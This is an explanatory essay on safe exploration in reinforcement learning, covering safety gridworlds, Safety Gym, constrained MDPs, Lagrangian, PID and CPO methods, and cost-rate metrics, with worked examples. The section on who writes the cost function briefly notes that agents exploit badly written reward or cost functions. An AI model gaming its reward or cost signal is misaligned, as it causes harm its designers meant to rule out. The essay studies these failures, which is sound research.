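# Safe exploration benchmarks and their near absence from safety tests for language agents

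## Why an agent that learns by trial and error can do harm

Safe exploration is the problem of keeping a machine from doing unacceptable harm while it learns by trial and error. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Researchers first studied it in robots, helicopters and industrial controllers. It now also applies to language agents, language models that act through tools such as a shell or a browser.

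A household robot has the job of carrying cups from a table to a sink. The room also holds a glass vase and a wicker basket, and nobody has told the robot which of them can break. The program that controls the robot is the *agent*. At each step, the agent observes the *state* of the room (where the robot and the objects are) and picks an *action*, such as rolling forward. It picks actions using a *policy*, usually a neural network whose numerical parameters, or weights, change in training. The *reward* is a number that the designer attaches to outcomes, such as +50 for a cup in the sink and −1 for every step, to discourage delay. One attempt at the job is an *episode*. When it ends, a *reset* puts everything back, with the cups on the table, the robot at the door and the vase whole.

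Resets are easy to overlook because a simulator can restore a broken vase with a line of code. In a real room, somebody has to sweep up the glass and buy another vase. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a method for agents that learn largely unattended. The method penalises the agent for entering states it cannot get out of, so that a person has to step in less often.

*Exploration* means taking actions that do not look best on current information, in order to get better information. Without it, the robot would forever repeat the first route that worked. A common method, called ε-greedy, picks a random action with probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise, and the designer lowers ε as training goes on. When ε is near 1, the robot acts almost at random. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a test suite for this problem, gives the example of a factory robot arm that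 flails at the start of training and could hit people nearby. The designer of the household robot can add a penalty for breakage, but the robot learns about the penalty only by incurring it. It usually has to break more than one vase to learn to avoid them, because each experience usually shifts the weights only a little.

### Harm while learning and harm afterwards

Suppose the robot trains for 1,000 episodes. It breaks 100 objects in the first 200 episodes, 30 in the next 300, and none in the last 500. The designer then stops training and tests the resulting policy, called the *final policy*, for another 100 episodes. The final policy breaks nothing in the test, although the robot broke 130 objects during training.

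Write c₁ for the number of objects broken in episode 1, c₂ for episode 2, and so on. The harm done during learning is the sum c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀₀₀, and each term comes from whatever policy the robot had at the time. The harm of the final policy is the expected number of breakages per episode under the last policy alone. Neither number fixes the other, as three imaginary robots show:

| How the robot learns | Objects broken in 1,000 training episodes | Objects broken in 100 test episodes afterwards |
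|---|---|---|
| From scratch, in the furnished room | 130 | 0 |
| From a person's demonstrations, then practice in the furnished room | 12 | 0 |
| In an empty room, then tested in the furnished one | 0 | 40 |

The test results do not show which robot broke 130 objects during training and which broke 12. But a designer who compared only those training counts would choose the robot trained in the empty room, which is the worst one to have at home.

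How much each number matters depends partly on how long the robot works after training. A final policy that breaks one object per 100 episodes will break about 10,000 objects over a million episodes, far more than the 130 broken during training. The comparison changes when even one failure is too many. *Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that a system should never try some actions, even to explore, because their consequences would be so disastrous.

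Researchers were slow to require measurements of safety both during learning and after it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as covering safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so a researcher can study either or both. The survey also describes a 2009 simulated helicopter competition in which the organisers scored performance only after the learning phase. García and Fernández remark that avoiding catastrophes during learning as well is of particular interest for real robots, which learn while operating rather than in a simulator.

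### The 2016 statement of the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents with machine learning. It illustrates all five with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping but not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" divides accidents into three kinds. In the first, the designer has written down the wrong objective, so even a perfectly trained robot would misbehave. In the second, the objective is right but impractical to check often. Safe exploration concerns the third, in which the objective is right but the agent causes harm because it does not yet know enough. Even if the reward function heavily penalizes mopping an electrical outlet, a robot may still do it once, before it has experienced the penalty.

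Standard exploration methods do not account for possible harm. An ε-greedy agent explores by choosing actions at random. R-max treats any action it has not tried enough times as if it gave the highest possible reward, so an agent using it would favor touching an electrical outlet it had never touched. More sophisticated exploration is not necessarily safer. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent that consistently follows a bad plan over many steps could do more damage than one that acts at random.

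Engineers usually deal with the danger by hard-coding a response to it. A learning helicopter can carry a fixed routine that takes over and gains height whenever the ground is too near. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, which is hardly true of an agent that runs a power grid. But Amodei and colleagues argue that a little prior knowledge often helps a lot. Someone curious about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

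Amodei and colleagues sort the research into six approaches. The first changes the agent's objective to give rare disasters more weight than they have in an average. The second starts from expert demonstrations, so the agent has less to learn by trial and error. The third moves as much exploration as possible into simulation, although Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot capture every complex situation. The fourth lets the agent explore freely where even its worst action is recoverable, as when a quadcopter flies high above the ground. The fifth restricts the agent to actions from which a trusted backup policy could recover. In the sixth, the agent asks a human before doing anything risky, but it may need to try too many things, too quickly, for a person to judge them.

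"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment using a suite of toy environments in which a careless agent would run into disaster. The dangers would follow enough of a pattern for a clever agent to predict them. The suite had to be broad because an agent could otherwise memorise the particular traps.

### A robot on an island

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of environments for eight safety problems. Each environment is a gridworld, a board of at most ten by ten cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) later noted that only one of them, island navigation, is designed to measure safe exploration.

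A robot starts on an island and has to reach a goal cell. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The robot is not waterproof, so if it enters the water it breaks and the episode ends. At every step the agent also receives a separate number, its distance in cells from the nearest water. Leike and colleagues require this number to stay above zero throughout, including while the agent is learning. The requirement is fair because an agent that used the number could notice it shrinking and turn back without ever having touched water.

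Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They repeated the training with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither had a mechanism for using the distance reading. Rainbow also started with entirely random moves and took 900,000 steps to reduce the random share to 1%, which must account for many of its accidents.

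This is the same problem as the robot's 130 breakages, but measured in an experiment. The evidence is modest because it comes from a single tiny map and from algorithms that weren't built for the task. How Leike and colleagues recorded the result matters more for what came later. Their official score in this environment is the reward, so a run that ends well looks good whatever happened earlier. To show the harm done during learning, they had to plot a running total of the steps into water alongside the score. Later suites recorded such harm in a separate cost signal.

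### Safety as being able to go back

In the island environment, the designers chose water as the harm. An older definition tries to avoid listing specific harms. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most theoretical guarantees for exploration assume the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. In such an environment, the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. Physical systems are rarely ergodic. A crashed helicopter cannot repair itself, and a skier who drops into a valley without a lift is stuck there.

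Moldovan and Abbeel therefore choose a home state and a probability δ. A policy is safe at level δ if, no matter when someone stops the experiment, the agent has a way to return home that succeeds with probability at least δ. Setting δ to 1 would forbid nearly everything, because an unlikely accident is always possible. This definition requires only a way to return home. Ray and colleagues summarise the idea more strictly, as the ability to reach any visited state from any other visited state, so that errors are reversible.

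The definition accounts for what the agent doesn't know. Suppose the robot goes through a door that locks behind it, and knows that one of two corridors leads back, but not which. Moldovan and Abbeel do not call this safe, even though a way back exists, because the robot has no single plan it can rely on. They also prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. Their algorithm instead imposes a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, but that rules out some safe exploration.

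In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Moldovan and Abbeel tried the idea on a map of uneven ground, with heights from 1 to 5. The agent could drop down any cliff but could climb only one level at a time. An R-max explorer jumped into places it could not leave. The safe explorer first checked for a way back, and it still mapped the whole area that it could reach from its starting point and return from.

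Ray and colleagues accept reversibility as a rule of thumb for some robots but reject it as a general definition of safety, because it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. A kitchen robot limited to reversible actions, for example, could not crack an egg. The definition also misses some harms. If the robot knocks a person over and the person gets up, the room returns to its earlier state, but the fall still hurt the person.

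Reversibility remains useful where actions can be undone. *Learning to Undo* (2025) added a rollback step to a simple learning algorithm and cut catastrophic failures and illegal actions by more than 99% in two benchmark environments. The experimenters switched off parts of the method one by one and found that rollback mattered most. The paper leaves to future work the question of what could serve as rollback for a physical robot.

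### Where the learning happens

Who suffers the harm of learning depends on when the agent learns, and there are three arrangements to keep apart.

An agent's weights can keep changing while people use it. A household robot that is still learning makes its mistakes, such as breaking vases, in the customer's home. Such an agent also has no final policy, strictly speaking, since the policy that passes a test on Monday may have changed by Friday. *Absolutist AI* cites two chatbots, Microsoft's Tay and Meta's BlenderBot 3, that learned racist behaviour from their conversations with users.

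Alternatively, the developer does all the training before release and then freezes the weights, as with most deployed language models. Any damage during training then happens in a laboratory or simulator, and a test of the final policy measures the harm that customers face. But training before release can still do harm if it takes place where people can be hurt. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the company was gathering driving data on public roads. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) counts her death as a failure of safe exploration. That stretches the term, since the car was collecting data, not trying out an action to see what would happen. But the harm did arise from the process of producing a better driver, and US accident investigators attributed it to the company's "inadequate safety culture" rather than to the software.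 The paper also describes a mixed arrangement at Tesla, which trains new models on data from cars it has already sold and then sends them to the whole fleet as an update.

An agent can also adapt while its weights stay frozen, through its context, the text a language model reads when it chooses its next action. If the household robot runs on such a model and keeps a record of what it has done, it can knock over a vase, see the breakage in its record, and avoid glass for the rest of the session. If someone then erases the record, the robot loses that lesson and may have to break another vase to relearn it. A test of the released model covers this harm only if it lets the model try things and counts what breaks in the process. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives an agent a task of this sort in five of the AI Safety Gridworlds. The agent receives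 the layout and the effects of its actions but no information about what is dangerous, so it has to learn that from experience.

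## Safety Gym: a separate cost signal and a limit on it

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, builds a count of accidents into the environment. The designers of the island gridworld had to plot that count separately. At every step, the agent receives one number for progress on its task and another for unsafe events. Researchers on safe exploration were each using their own environments and measurements, which made it hard to compare their methods. Ray and colleagues, who created Safety Gym, therefore also proposed that the field express safety requirements in one mathematical form, the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP).

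### A reward, a cost and a budget

Eitan Altman set out the theory of constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) in a 1999 book. A CMDP has the states, actions and reward of ordinary reinforcement learning, plus a cost and a limit on that cost.

At step t the household robot receives a reward rₜ, as before. It now also receives a cost cₜ, which is 1 if it breaks something at that step and 0 if it doesn't. Over an episode of T steps the rewards add up to one total and the costs to another. Both totals vary from episode to episode, because chance affects the room and the robot's choices, so the theory works with averages. For a policy π,

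J_r(π) = the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

J_c(π) = the expected value of c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T

The designer picks a cost budget d, and the problem becomes:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Suppose a hasty policy earns 45 points per episode and breaks an object in half of its episodes, so that J_c = 0.5. A careful policy earns 38 points and breaks an object in one episode out of twenty, so that J_c = 0.05. A third policy leaves the robot standing at the door, where it breaks nothing but loses 100 points to the step penalty. A budget of 0.1 rules out the hasty policy regardless of its reward, and the careful policy is the better of the remaining two. A budget of 0.5 allows all three, so the hasty policy is best because it earns the most.

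A careful policy gets no credit for staying well under the limit. Ray and colleagues think this suits safety requirements, because reducing the cost signal below some point usually doesn't make a system usefully safer. Multi-objective reinforcement learning also keeps the two goals separate, but it has no standard equivalent of this limit.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) states the general definition, which allows several costs, each with its own limit. It also discounts future costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Discounting is routine for rewards, but it is odd for harm, because with γ = 0.99 a vase broken at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a vase broken at the start. Ray and colleagues left discounting out of their experiments, so their J_c is a plain average count. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor suite, keeps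 the formalism by pairing each cost function with a threshold, and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls a policy feasible if its expected total cost stays within a threshold.

Safety Gym supplies the cost at each step but no budget. Ray and colleagues leave the budget to the system's designer. For example, a factory and a hospital might tolerate different numbers of collisions from the same robot. In all their own experiments, they set the budget at d = 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. A policy could therefore act unsafely on 2.5% of its steps, on average, and stay within the budget.

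### Robots, tasks and things to avoid

Each environment is a simulated floor with a robot, a task and some clutter. Point, the simplest robot, moves on a flat plane and has one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels with separate motors, so it has to coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and must learn to walk before it can do anything else.

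Any of the robots can face any of three tasks. In Goal, it drives to a marked circle, which then jumps to a new random place. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit up. In Push, it shoves a box into a marked circle. The clutter comes in five kinds:

| Element | What it is | What incurs a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor with no physical substance | Entering it |
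| Vase | A small, light block standing for something fragile | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A rigid obstacle that doesn't move | Touching it |
| Button | A button other than the lit one | Pressing it |
| Gremlin | An object that moves around quickly | Touching it |

By default, the cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. The environment reports a separate cost for each kind of element and an overall cost. Ray and colleagues used only the overall cost, so a robot that touched a vase and a gremlin in the same step incurred a cost of 1.

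Safety Gym combines three robots, three tasks and three difficulty levels into 27 environments. The nine at level 0 contain nothing unsafe, and researchers use them to check that an algorithm can learn the task. The other 18 have constraints, with denser clutter at level 2 than at level 1. Every episode starts with a new random layout. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had warned that an agent could memorise the traps in a narrow test suite, but memorising them doesn't help when the layout keeps changing. The robot has to learn to recognise hazards from its sensor readings and avoid them wherever they appear.

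### One episode of PointGoal

PointGoal1 combines the Point robot, the Goal task and level 1 clutter, which consists of eight hazards and one vase. The robot senses its surroundings through simulated lidar, with a separate set of readings for each kind of object. It can detect a hazard from a distance, but the readings don't mark hazards as bad.

The reward is mostly for getting closer. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation, which describes the task as carried over from Safety Gym, gives it as rₜ = (D_last − D_now)β, where D is the distance to the goal before and after the step and β is a scaling factor. The robot also gets a bonus on arrival. Take β and the bonus both as 1, put the goal 2 units away, and let the robot cover 0.02 units per step. A hazard lies across the straight line between them. The robot drives through it:

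| Step | Distance before and after | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 → 1.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 41 (enters the hazard) | 1.20 → 1.18 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 60 (last step inside) | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 61 | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 100 (arrives) | 0.02 → 0.00 | 1.02 | 0 |

The trip earns a reward of 3 points and incurs a separate cost of 20. The reward is the same inside the hazard as outside, so an algorithm that uses only the reward gets no signal to avoid the hazard.

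Suppose a detour takes 125 steps. It also earns 3 points, because the distance rewards add up to 2 by any route, and it incurs no cost. If every goal in the episode is like this one, a robot that always drives straight reaches ten goals in 1,000 steps, for a reward of 30 and a cost of 200, while a robot that always takes the detour reaches eight, for a reward of 24 and a cost of 0. A cost budget of 25 rules out always driving straight.

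### The case against a penalty

A designer could instead pick a penalty λ and train an ordinary agent on a single reward, rₜ − λcₜ. Ray and colleagues object that the designer cannot work out λ from a safety requirement before running the algorithm.

In the PointGoal example, the straight driver scores 30 − 200λ and the careful one scores 24. The scores are equal at λ = 0.03. At λ = 0.02, the straight driver scores 26, so the trained robot goes through every hazard because the reward it gains by saving time exceeds the penalty.

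Raising the penalty too far can keep the robot from learning to drive. Say that an early policy earns 2 points per episode and spends 50 steps in hazards. With λ = 0.05 it scores −0.5, while a robot that stands still scores 0. Training therefore pushes the robot towards standing still, and it never finds the detours that would have earned it 24 points. Only penalties between 0.03 and 0.04 avoid both failures. The lower limit depends on how much time a detour takes and the upper limit on how clumsy the early policy is, and the designer knows neither in advance.

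No value in that range corresponds to the budget of 25 either. Each shortcut through a hazard saves 25 steps, worth 0.6 points, and incurs a penalty of 20λ. If one shortcut is worth taking, they all are, so the best policy for a given penalty has a cost of either 200 or 0. At λ = 0.03, the two policies score the same.

Real training runs go wrong in the same two ways. Achiam and Held's team rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and charged it a cost for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot incurred very high costs. With a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. The team was promoting a rival method and tried only 1, 5 and 50, so some value between 1 and 5 may well have worked, but finding it would have meant training the robot again. A value that works for one robot also may not suit another.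 *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) reports that robots able to earn high rewards needed larger penalties, and that the same penalties often left robots that earned less with very poor policies.

The problem also arises outside robotics. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a general case against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. In one of their examples, a neural network needed at least half its parameters set to zero, and searching for the right penalty took seven full training runs. In a simulator, those runs waste computing time, but a robot that breaks 130 objects each time it trains would break about 900 over seven runs.

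Sometimes no fixed penalty gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example, shown here with a limit of 0.5. The task is to find the x between 0 and π/2 that makes cos x as small as possible while sin x stays at or below 0.5. The answer is π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5. If a penalty replaces the limit, the task becomes minimising cos x + c·sin x for a fixed c. This curve is shaped like a hill, so its lowest point is always at one end and never at π/6, whatever the value of c. If c is below 1, the lowest point is at π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0, which uses none of the allowance and makes cos x as large as it can be.

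OpenAI describes the alternative as picking outcomes instead of trade-offs. Its example is a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that in well-behaved (convex) problems, a fixed penalty of exactly the right size has the same solution as the constraint.

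A stated limit is also harder to relax without anyone noticing. Raising it from 25 to 50 visibly weakens the requirement, but lowering λ from 0.035 to 0.025, which also weakens it, looks like routine tuning. I find it hard to see what λ = 0.035 would mean to a reader who wants to know whether a system is safe enough.

Ray and colleagues also object that fixed penalties do not limit harm during learning. A penalty of 0.035 might eventually produce a robot that avoids every hazard, but it places no limit on how many hazards the robot enters before then. A constraint could limit this if every policy used during training had to satisfy it, but J_c(π) ≤ d is a condition on one policy, and training runs through thousands. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the CMDP framework provides no way to keep exploration within the limit or to measure how far it strays, which is why they also recommended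 averaging the cost over the whole of training.

So the argument about choosing λ is the stronger of the two, but it has limits. Constrained problems can be hard to solve, and Ray and colleagues hand-tuned the settings of their constrained algorithms too. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be the better choice for a mere preference, such as a smooth ride.

### Who writes the cost function

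A limit on cost prevents harm only to the extent that the cost function measures that harm. Many AI safety researchers worry most about *alignment*, the problem of getting an agent to do what its user intends, and they have seen many agents exploit badly written reward functions. To them, constrained reinforcement learning seems only to move the problem, because designers can get the cost function wrong as well as the reward function.

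PointGoal1 shows how this could happen. The environment contains one vase, but only hazards incur a cost. The designers left the vase out of the cost on purpose, but a robot that avoided the hazards and knocked over the vase in every episode would still have a perfect safety record. It would have the same record if the designers had left the vase out by mistake.

Ray and colleagues reply that nobody has to write the cost by hand. Researchers already train reward functions on human data, for example by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer, and the same techniques can produce a cost function. Later work includes *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023), which derives its constraints from examples of behaviour. Constraints therefore don't have to depend on hand-written rules, but learned rules can still be wrong, since people can forget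 to show or mention a vase just as a programmer can.

Ray and colleagues also conjecture that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s makes safety easier to learn and to reuse. A reward function for assembling widgets is little help in teaching a robot to assemble doodads, but a cost for hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. This is plausible for hitting people, but less so for rules that depend on the job, since a robot that has learned never to touch a vase can't dust one. They report no experiment on this, but suggest one for others to run, in which an agent moves to a new task under its old safety requirements to see whether it forgets them.

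### What a budget permits

A budget above zero permits some harm, and an agent that maximises reward will use the allowance whenever harm saves time. In the PointGoal example, the careful robot takes no unsafe steps and earns 24 points, but a budget of 25 allows a higher score. Each shortcut adds 0.6 points and 20 unsafe steps, so the best policy averages 1.25 shortcuts per episode, which earns 24.75 points and uses the whole budget. That trade is reasonable when the hazard is a circle painted on a simulated floor, but few designers would want it if the circle stood for a place where people walk.

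The budget also limits only the average cost per episode. A robot that spends 250 steps in hazards in one episode out of ten, and none in the other nine, has a J_c of 25 and passes, as does a robot that spends 25 steps in hazards in every episode. Each unsafe step counts as 1, so brushing against a vase counts as much as being struck by a gremlin. A designer can fix this by giving worse events a higher cost or a separate budget.

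A much smaller limit does give some protection in each episode. When every unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, the probability of an episode with any unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of such steps. A limit of 0.01 therefore guarantees that, on average, at least 99 episodes in 100 have no unsafe steps, while a limit of 25 gives no such guarantee. A limit of zero rules out unsafe steps altogether, because the number of unsafe steps is never negative and can average zero only if it is always zero. But an untrained robot that moves at random through a cluttered room will almost certainly exceed that limit at once.

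*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common forms of the constraint, some of them stricter than a limit on the expected total cost. One limits the probability that an agent enters an unsafe state at any point in an episode. Another requires the total cost to stay within the limit in every episode, with probability 1, which would exclude the robot with one terrible episode in ten. A third applies the limit at every step, and researchers have used it for planetary exploration and medical treatment, where the agent must be safe even while learning. The expected total remains one of the most popular forms, according to Wachi and colleagues, because it has the same mathematical structure as the reward, so algorithms can handle both in the same way. Limits on the probability of any accident are much harder to handle directly,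 and most methods rely on approximations or extra assumptions, such as knowing in advance how the system moves.

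## Learning within the limit, and counting the harm done on the way

A cost budget defines which policies are acceptable, but an untrained agent still needs a way to find one. The usual way is the *Lagrangian method*. The agent trains on reward minus a penalty for cost, weighted by λ. Instead of keeping λ fixed, the training algorithm adjusts it after each batch of episodes by comparing the measured cost with the budget.

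### A penalty that adjusts itself

If J_c is the average cost per episode in the latest batch and d is the budget, the update is:

new λ = λ + K(J_c − d), or 0 if that is negative

The penalty λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and the constant K sets how fast it changes. The penalty rises when the cost is over budget and falls when it is under. It never goes below zero, because a negative penalty would reward the agent for doing harm.

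The PointGoal robot still has a budget of 25. It does better by taking shortcuts through hazards when λ is below 0.03, and by taking detours when λ is above 0.03. Each update changes the policy only a little, so suppose that an update lowers the cost per episode by 10 for every 0.01 that λ is above 0.03, and raises it by 10 for every 0.01 below. K is 0.001, λ starts at 0.02, and the first measured cost is 45.

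At the first update, the cost is 20 over budget, so λ rises by 0.02 to 0.04. The robot takes fewer shortcuts and its cost drops to 35. At the second update, the cost is still 10 over budget, so λ rises to 0.05 and the cost drops to 15. At the third, the cost is 10 under budget, so λ falls to 0.04. But 0.04 is still above 0.03, so the cost keeps falling, to 5, and the robot wastes time on detours it doesn't need to stay within budget. Over the next three updates, λ falls to 0.01, the robot goes back to its shortcuts, and the cost climbs to 45. By then λ is back at 0.02 and the cycle repeats.

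The cost oscillates because λ is a running total of past violations of the limit. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is falling fast, so λ is near its peak when the cost reaches the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that engineers know this behaviour as badly tuned integral control, in which the correction trails the error by a quarter of a cycle. They saw oscillations, or overshoots that were slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. Proofs show that the Lagrangian method eventually reaches a policy within the limit, but they assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy. An agent can therefore go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

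Stooke and colleagues borrowed the standard engineering remedy, *PID control*, which stands for proportional, integral and derivative. Their penalty is the sum of three terms, again with a floor of zero:

λ = K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (running total of past excesses) + K_D × (latest rise in cost)

The middle term is the ordinary Lagrangian method. The first responds to the current excess and disappears as soon as the excess does. The third raises the penalty while the cost is climbing, even if it is still under the limit, and does nothing while the cost is falling. In the PointGoal example, adding only the first term, with K_P = 0.001, is enough to stop the oscillation:

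| Update | Measured cost, standard method | New λ | Measured cost, with proportional term | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0.04 | 45 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.05 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.04 | 25 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.02 | 25 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.01 | 25 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 35 | 0.02 | 25 | 0.03 |

Real robots don't settle so neatly, because measured costs are noisy and the right penalty changes as the robot gets better at its task. Still, the proportional term damped most of the oscillations in the experiments. Raising K_I also damped them, but at high values the noise made λ swing between extremes and the robots earned less reward. With the proportional term, they kept most of their reward over a wide range of settings.

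How much PID control helps is not settled. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, reports no significant difference between the PID and ordinary versions, even after a lot of tuning. In one of its comparisons, a simulated car had a lower average training cost with PID control (13.72) than without it (16.65), but the worst 1% of costs started higher, at 83 compared with about 64.

### Solving for a safe step

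Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) aims to keep the policy within the cost limit throughout training. Before each update, it predicts the new policy's cost and looks for the most rewarding change that keeps the predicted cost within the limit, rather than raising a penalty after the limit has been exceeded.

The prediction uses data that the current policy has just collected, so it is reliable only for policies that behave similarly. CPO therefore searches only a *trust region*, the set of policies whose action probabilities differ from the current ones by no more than a small amount δ. Each update solves this problem:

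maximise the predicted gain in reward, subject to

J_c(current policy) + predicted change in cost ≤ d, and

difference between new and current policy ≤ δ

Solving this exactly for a neural network would take too long, so CPO approximates reward and cost as linear functions of the network's weights, which makes the problem quick to solve. The solution includes a multiplier, like λ, but CPO calculates it from scratch at each update. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region would meet it, CPO ignores reward for that update and takes a step that reduces cost.

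The method comes with a guarantee, which Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in full. If the algorithm could solve each problem exactly, the cost of the new policy would exceed d by at most

√(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any state. Achiam's experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, which makes the bound about 5,600ε. Even if ε is only 0.1, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by 560, yet costs of 0 or 1 per step can't add up to more than 200 with that discount factor. The guarantee therefore excludes nothing in this case, and any evidence that CPO keeps agents safe has to come from experiments.

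The first experiments used the circle task described earlier and another in which simulated robots had to collect apples without touching bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all of these tasks. A Lagrangian method with the same kind of trust region usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. In one case, the cost stayed low until a four-legged robot learned to run, at around the 350th update, and then spiked because the penalty couldn't rise fast enough.

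### One number for a whole training run

To compare such methods, researchers had either looked at graphs of cost and preferred those with fewer or smaller spikes, or counted unsafe events. Ray and colleagues endorsed counting and proposed a standard form of it, the *cost rate*:

ρ_c = (all cost incurred during training) / (number of steps in training)

The count covers everything the agent does while it trains, however safely it behaves in a separate test afterwards.

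Ray and colleagues call the choice "potentially controversial" and give several reasons for it. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened per step, and the rate, unlike a total, can be compared between runs of somewhat different lengths. They considered counting only violations, meaning cost above the budget, but rejected this because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk, whether or not they fall within the budget. The cost rate is also easy to check against the budget. If episodes last T steps, the average training episode met the budget exactly when ρ_c × T ≤ d.

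With a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the target cost rate is 0.025. Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps each, so a run that exactly meets the target contains 250,000 unsafe steps. In the PointGoal example, where crossing a hazard takes 20 steps, that amounts to 12,500 crossings. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, which at the same rate would include 2.5 million unsafe steps. These unsafe steps are harmless in a simulator, but training a real robot this way would require a far smaller budget or a far shorter run.

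Ray and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses, one of which is that averaging over a long run can hide harm done early on. Suppose a robot spends 10% of its first million steps in hazards and 1% of its steps after that. After a million steps it has taken 100,000 unsafe steps, and its cost rate of 0.1 is four times the target. After 10 million steps it has taken 190,000 unsafe steps, nearly twice as many, but its cost rate has fallen to 0.019, which meets the target.

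The cost rate also hides oscillation. The standard method in the table above has costs of 45, 35, 15, 5, 15 and 35 per episode, which average 25. A robot with a steady cost of 25 would have the same cost rate, although the oscillating robot broke the limit half the time.

A count of excess cost does show this difference. Stooke and colleagues used one only a year later, even though Achiam is an author of both papers. They added up the amount by which the average cost exceeded the limit at each update. On that measure the oscillating robot scores 40 per cycle and the steady one scores 0. But the steady robot would score 0 even after 10 million steps, 250,000 of them unsafe. The excess count measures how well an algorithm keeps to a limit. The cost rate, together with the length of the run, is a better guide to how much harm it does.

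### What the first comparison found

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on all 18 Safety Gym environments with constraints. Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, are standard reinforcement learning methods that limit how far the policy moves in one update, and they ignored the constraints. The other three were CPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. The team trained each algorithm three times in each environment, with a different random seed each time.

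Because some environments are more dangerous than others, they divided every result by that of unconstrained PPO in the same environment and then averaged. "Return" is the reward per episode at the end of training, and "violation" is the amount by which the final cost per episode exceeds 25:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost rate | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.004 | 1.132 |
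| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |

The Lagrangian methods ended almost within the limit, but they gave up two-thirds or more of the reward. They reduced violations by about 98% but the cost rate by only about 75%. Violation counts only cost above the 25 units that the limit allows, while the cost rate counts all of it, so the difference doesn't show that most of the harm came early in training. If unconstrained PPO had a cost of 100 per episode throughout training, a run that stayed exactly at the limit would have a violation of 0 and a cost rate of 0.25. The remaining cost rate may therefore be mostly harm that the limit allowed.

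The averages also hide large differences between robots. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 of the reference reward with Point but 0.054 with Doggo, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.0 with Doggo. Unconstrained PPO earned high rewards with Doggo, so the robot could learn to walk. The constrained versions hardly ever learned to do so safely, so their few safety violations with this robot mean little.

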